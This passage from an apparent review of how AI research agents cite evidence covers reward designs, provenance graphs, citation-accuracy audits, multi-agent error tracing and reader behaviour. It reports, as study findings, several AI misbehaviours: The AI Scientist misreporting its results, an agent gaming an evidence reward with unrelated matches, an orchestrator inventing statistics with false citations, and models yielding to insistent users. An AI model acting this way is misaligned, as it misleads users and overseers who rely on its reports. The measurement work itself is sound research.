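Source match is 1 if the answer agrees with the kind of information the agent named, and 0 otherwise. SOAR raised average accuracy from 37.2% to 41.4%.

Huang and colleagues report that separating the two kinds of information reduced the fabrication rate by 9.3 points, and that the source reward reduced it by another 2.7. The separation therefore seems to have contributed more, although they call the reward the primary driver of the reduction.

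Part of the reduction may come from a change in what counts as fabrication. In SOAR, the information supplied to the agent includes facts the model recalled. If the model recalls that the signing took place in Paris, the judge can treat the answer as grounded, whereas the same recollection counts as fabrication in Search-R1. SOAR's trail is still better because it shows that "Paris" came from memory, but the claim has no new support. Counting only retrieved pages as support would show how much fabrication fell in the ordinary sense.

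The source label also applies to the whole answer, although the Louisiana answer combines memory and search. If memory and the search results both contain the answer, either label earns the reward, so the label doesn't show which one the model relied on.

### Rewarding a chain of evidence

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward the trail directly. Their training questions combine several facts, which a language model separates into statements with blanks. The earlier question about the director of a Steve Cochran film would become:

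- [actor] played Sheriff Roy Coffee in *Bonanza*
- [film] starred Steve Cochran and [actor]
- [director] directed [film]

A judge model checks whether the final response fills in the blanks and whether the cited pages support the completed statements. A program then checks whether each supported statement connects to the answer through other supported statements. The evidence score is the share of statements that pass both checks. The agent that answered "Sam Peckinpah" had identified the actor but no film, so none of its supported statements would connect to the answer and its score would be 0.

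The reward is:

reward = correctness × (0.7 + 0.3 × evidence score ÷ best evidence score in the group)

Suppose one right answer has support for all three statements and another has support only for the last. The first earns 1 and the second earns 0.8. A correct guess with no support earns 0.7, and a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of its support. Because the score is relative to the best in the group, a poorly supported right answer can still earn 1 if no other attempt is better.

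The researchers compared three versions of a 30-billion-weight agent on BrowseComp questions that all three could solve, which had an average of 10.1 statements each. Before reinforcement learning, the agent cited 3.8 pages and supported 6.2 statements per question. After training on correctness alone, it cited 3.5 pages and supported 5.3 statements. With the evidence reward, it cited 4.3 pages and supported 6.6 statements. On the full BrowseComp set, with the longer context limit, accuracy was 18.9% after training on correctness alone and 24.8% with the evidence reward.

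Restricting the reward to right answers and checking the connection both improved accuracy. Also rewarding evidence in wrong attempts lowered a 4-billion-parameter agent's BrowseComp accuracy from 17.5% to 13.3%. Removing the connection check lowered it to 15.1%, and the agent learned to find entities that fitted individual statements but had nothing to do with its answer.

This method rewards an agent for citing pages that support its answer, whether or not it relied on them, so an agent that already knows the answer can earn the full reward by finding pages to cite. The judge also checks each statement against all the cited pages together, so the method does not link claims to particular passages.

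Other rewards score long reports claim by claim. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a claim scores 1 if its cited text fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim scores 1 only if the judge decides it doesn't need a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of the reward on citation content and 40% on format. Its judge can rate a statement "fully supported" when the source supports most of it, so the Louisiana answer's first sentence might pass with "Paris" unsupported.

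### A proposal for claim-level auditability

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents should record the links between claims and evidence as they work. It cites The AI Scientist, an automated research system that reported improved training efficiency although its own results showed higher use of computing resources. The system logged what it ran, but evaluators spent hours reconstructing how it had reached that conclusion.

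The proposed record is a graph, or network, of three kinds of item. Sources have an address, an excerpt and a retrieval time. Reasoning steps have an inference, its type and the model that made it. Claims have a statement and its place in the text. Labeled links show whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another, and each supporting link has a strength from 0 to 1. The proposal includes four measures, applied here to the Louisiana answer:

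| Measure | Definition | Louisiana answer |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to a source | 2 of 3 |
| Provenance soundness | Share of claim-citation pairs in which the source supports the claim | 2 of 3 |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports | No conflicts found |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim | Needs a test with people |

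The definitions need more work. In one place, the paper explains its example's soundness of 0.25 as one valid citation pair in four, and in another as one traceable claim in four, but the example contains only three claims.

If another page dated the signing to May 2, an ordinary agent could choose April 30 without mentioning the conflict. The graph would include that page, linked to the April 30 date as a contradiction, and a record of how the agent resolved the conflict. But contradiction transparency covers only the sources an agent retrieves, so an agent that finds only agreeing pages has no conflicts to report, even if the subject is heavily disputed.

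Agreement between sources can also be misleading. *LaunderBench* (2026) gives the example of several pages that date a town's founding to 1204. Their citations all lead back to one anonymous forum post by someone who admitted to guessing. Each page supports the claim, so the trail reveals the problem only if it also records where the pages got the date.

A graph can help an agent decide what to search for next. *Argus* (2026) labels claims as supported, contradicted or unverified, then sends new queries about the weak points. In the Louisiana example, "signed in Paris" would be unverified, so the agent would search again to check that claim.

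Rasheed and colleagues want checks to run while the agent writes and to block unverified claims. They argue that automated checks take milliseconds per claim and that preventing errors saves more time than the checks add. They do not measure how long the checks take in a working system. Comparing sources could take a lot of computation, since a report with 40 sources has 780 pairs that might contradict each other. The model also has to write the reasoning steps, which adds tokens, and its explanation may not match what determined its answer.

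### Confidence at each step

Deliberative Searcher's reward depends only on its final confidence, but training also changes the confidence values it states earlier. After a poor search, GRPO can reinforce an unjustified confidence of 9 as much as a justified 2 if the attempt ends well.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments show that training a model on one statement doesn't necessarily make its other statements reliable. When they trained a model to acknowledge a suggestion's influence in its reasoning, balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50 in the final answer. When they trained only the final statement, it contradicted the model's earlier draft in 26% of responses that contained a draft, up from 2%. These experiments concern sources rather than confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about Deliberative Searcher.

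The log should include the intermediate confidence values, because the model wrote them and they may help explain why it kept searching. They should not appear beside claims as probabilities until someone has tested them. To do that, a developer could stop the agent after each step, have it answer, and compare its confidence with whether the answer was correct. Chhikara's results suggest fitting a separate correction for each stage.

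## Do evidence trails hold up when checked?

Most citations in AI-written answers lead to a working page on the right subject, but the page often doesn't support the claim. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found that 24% to 94% of citations supported their claims, depending on the system and the test.

### Citation precision and recall

An auditor scores a trail by splitting the answer into separate claims and comparing each one with the sources cited for it. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their cited sources.

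Suppose the earlier invented answer about the Louisiana Purchase cited an extra passage for the ratification, and also gave the price but cited the wrong passage for it:

| Claim | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed on April 30 | | Cited, supports | |
| Signed in Paris | | Cited, does not support | |
| Ratified on October 20 | | Cited, does not support | Cited, supports |
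| Cost $15 million | Not cited, supports | | Cited, does not support |

Two of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 40%. Two of the four claims cite a passage that supports them, so recall is 50%. An auditor needs both numbers, because an answer with one good citation and three uncited claims would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Neither number measures whether the claims are true. "Signed in Paris" fails the check even though it is correct, and a false claim copied accurately from an unreliable page would pass.

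### How reliable are automatic judges?

Checking by hand is slow, so large audits use a language model as the judge. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) needed about 80,000 judgements of whether a page supported a statement. On a sample of 100, the model's judgements correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62).

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had people sort 50 sentences into six categories, such as "hallucination" and "no issues". Their judge picked the same category 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 between the judge and the final human labels and 0.71 between pairs of people. Since people also disagreed with each other, some of the judge's disagreements probably involve sentences that people find hard too.

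A judge's mistakes make good and bad systems look more alike:

measured precision = true precision × share of good citations accepted + (1 − true precision) × share of bad citations accepted

If a judge accepts 90% of good citations and 20% of bad ones, a system with a true precision of 90% scores 83%, and one with a true precision of 30% scores 41%.

An audit tool can also produce the errors it reports. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models pointed to works that could not be found. The corrected version (2026) traced each of these citations to a reference in the survey authors' own files and withdrew the result.

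### AI search and deep research in 2025

DeepTRACE separates the information in the Louisiana table into two grids. A cell in the citation matrix is 1 if the statement cites the source. A cell in the support matrix is 1 if the source supports the statement. Then:

citation accuracy = cells that are 1 in both ÷ cells that are 1 in the citation matrix

citation thoroughness = cells that are 1 in both ÷ cells that are 1 in the support matrix

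Citation accuracy is the same as precision, so it is 40% in the example. Thoroughness is two in three, because the answer doesn't cite passage 1 for the price.

In August 2025, Venkit and colleagues asked nine public services 303 questions, of which 168 were about debated issues and 135 came from experts in various fields. Four of the services were ordinary AI search, and five were deep research modes, which search for longer and write full reports. The table shows all eight DeepTRACE measures.

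| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 search | GPT-5 deep research | Four other deep research modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Answers to debate questions that give only one side | 69.7% | 54.7% | 63.1–94.8% |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers in the most confident language | 16.4% | 15.2% | 0–19.6% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question | 41.1% | 87.5% | 12.4–45.5% |
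| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the answer never cites | 51.7% | 0% | 14.5–66.3% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source | 58.9% | 12.5% | 53.6–97.5% |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support the statements | 32.8% | 87.5% | 5.5–63.2% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 31.4% | 79.1% | 50.3–72.3% |
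| Citation thoroughness | Possible good citations that the answer includes | 17.9% | 87.5% | 9.1–83.5% |

Deep research more than doubled GPT-5's citation accuracy. Perplexity's deep research was less one-sided than its ordinary search (63% compared with over 83%) and was overconfident much less often. But 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in its listed sources, compared with at most 47% in ordinary search.

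Some of these figures look unreliable. Three of GPT-5's results are exactly 87.5% and a fourth is 12.5%, the difference between 87.5% and 100%, which may be a copying error. Perplexity's reports averaged about seven relevant statements, and 97.5% of those were unsupported, so most reports had no supported relevant statements. Yet its citation accuracy of 58% implies about three accurate citations per report, most of which would have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant. The abstract gives a range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy, but GPT-5's ordinary search scored below 40%, and Gemini's figure is 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text.

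### Newer audits

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. A program opened every cited link, and a judge model checked whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
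| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who only glances at the linked page would therefore miss most of the failures. Newer models were not always better. Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

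The scoring may be too harsh. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a citation meant for one sentence can produce several failures. The relevance judge also received only 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down.

Citations became less accurate when agents could search more. With a limit of two tool calls, the cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's cited claims. This fell to 45.9% when the limit was ten and 16.7% when it was 150. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, but longer reports may also have more sentences per citation, which would lower the score under their method. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Its percentages are consistent with very small samples (another of its scores, 61.7%, matches 29 out of 47),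 so chance could explain part of that drop.

Other tests give higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists earlier DeepResearch Bench results ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so differences in models and scoring must explain much of the gap. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

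The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists assess AI answers to questions about the news, instead of using a judge model. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC. The trade press article *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy errors. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

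Chatbots that cite sources more often aren't necessarily more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate of six chatbots (84.7%) but answered 93.7% of questions correctly, while GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% and answered 85.0% correctly. The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31. With only six chatbots, a correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this test could easily have missed a real relationship.

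### Where errors enter a research system

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch and colleagues developed a way to find out which agent introduced an error. They compare each agent's output only with the input that agent received, and sort the errors into four types:

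- **Hallucination:** the input doesn't support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the sentence depends on input that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept only some of the citations the sentence needs.

They tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. The table shows how often each agent's sentences or extracts contained an error.

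| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, condensing one page | 3.8% | 0.9–6.4% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, combining several pages | 62.0% | | |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, who drafts chapters | | 61.6% | |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Final errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

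Agents made few errors when they summarized a single page but many more when they combined pages. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most of the orchestrator's errors were faulty citations. For example, MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model throughout, the orchestrator often invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them.

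The tracing method overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first error. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The standard errors for recall are three to four points, so the gains in recall could be due to chance.

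### Pages that matter without containing the answer

A page can be essential to a search even if it doesn't contain the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It used her name in its next query and found the party.

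To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran an agent with 7 billion weights on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They deleted each passage it had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. A passage counted as useful if, on balance, deleting it made the answer worse, made the next query less effective or led to more searches. They also measured how much each passage on its own helped a model answer the question.

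Across 23,322 deletions, the correlation between the two measures was −0.026, so a passage's apparent relevance hardly predicted whether the agent needed it. Search engine scores predicted this no better. The researchers classify 35.7% of passages as "bridge" evidence, which the agent needed but which didn't help on its own. They acknowledge that this isn't a separate finding. Only 3.3% of passages helped on their own, so two unrelated measures would produce almost the same share of bridge evidence.

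Random variation may also have hidden a real relationship. Deleting a passage made some answers worse and others better, with a slight improvement on average. Any change to a model's input can alter what it does next, so some passages probably seemed useful by chance. Changing the order of the passages without deleting any would show how large this effect is.

The evidence is stronger for names of people, places and other entities. Names that were more common in relevant passages appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages.

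### Do agents use evidence that corrects them?

An agent can receive the right evidence and still repeat an earlier mistake. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected wrong answers that four open models had given from memory, then asked each model the same questions again with passages that contained the right answer. In some cases, the conversation also included the model's earlier wrong answer, either as its own statement ("The answer is X") or as a claim from a user who was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows how often the models then answered correctly.

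| Model | No earlier answer | Model's own confident answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Three of the models were largely unaffected by their own earlier answer, but Nemotron was not. It repeated the wrong answer 7.5% of the time when the earlier statement was a guess, 27.5% when it was confident and 49.1% when the user insisted. When the user insisted, GPT-OSS-120B repeated the wrong answer in only 4.7% of cases but abstained in 8.3%, up from 0.4%. Some of these abstentions may be refusals to confirm the user's claim.

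Wording mattered even more when the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. A confident earlier answer made Gemma abstain 31.9 percentage points less often, even though it should abstain when evidence is missing. An insistent user made GPT-OSS-120B abstain 41.3 percentage points more often.

Models can also fail when the search returns the right page. In a smaller test with about 25 questions, the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the model's input worked better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with an unhelpful passage. But in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit and gave no answer, even though it had the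 passage from the start.

### Do readers open citations?

Few readers check the sources that AI systems cite. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but clicked on only about 12% of them and hovered over 22%. They still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

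People report more clicking in surveys. According to GIJN, a network for investigative journalism, the Reuters Institute's 2026 news survey found that 42% of chatbot users say they always or often click through to the original source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports 4%, but as a share of all respondents. The two figures agree because only about 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week. Of those who click, 44% say they want to verify facts.

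Citations can make an answer more appealing even when they don't support it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where people ask a question, receive two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The researchers used a judge model to classify the citations in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning (0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). If these coefficients refer to one standard deviation more citations, as is usual for this kind of model, that many more of either type would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

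These are only correlations, and answers with many citations may also be better in other ways. By contrast, *SciArena* (2025) found that users of a similar platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that supported the text. A later analysis of that platform, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), found that people slightly preferred answers with fewer citations.

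Experiments show that citations help only readers who check them carefully. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked citations more often also trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they already had doubts. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found no evidence that participants noticed invalid references, although those who saw references spent more time on the first answer and clicked more. An earlier experiment described in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that sources made people more confident in their responses. Verifying the sources helped them judge when to rely on the AI, but they still sometimes relied on it when they shouldn't have.
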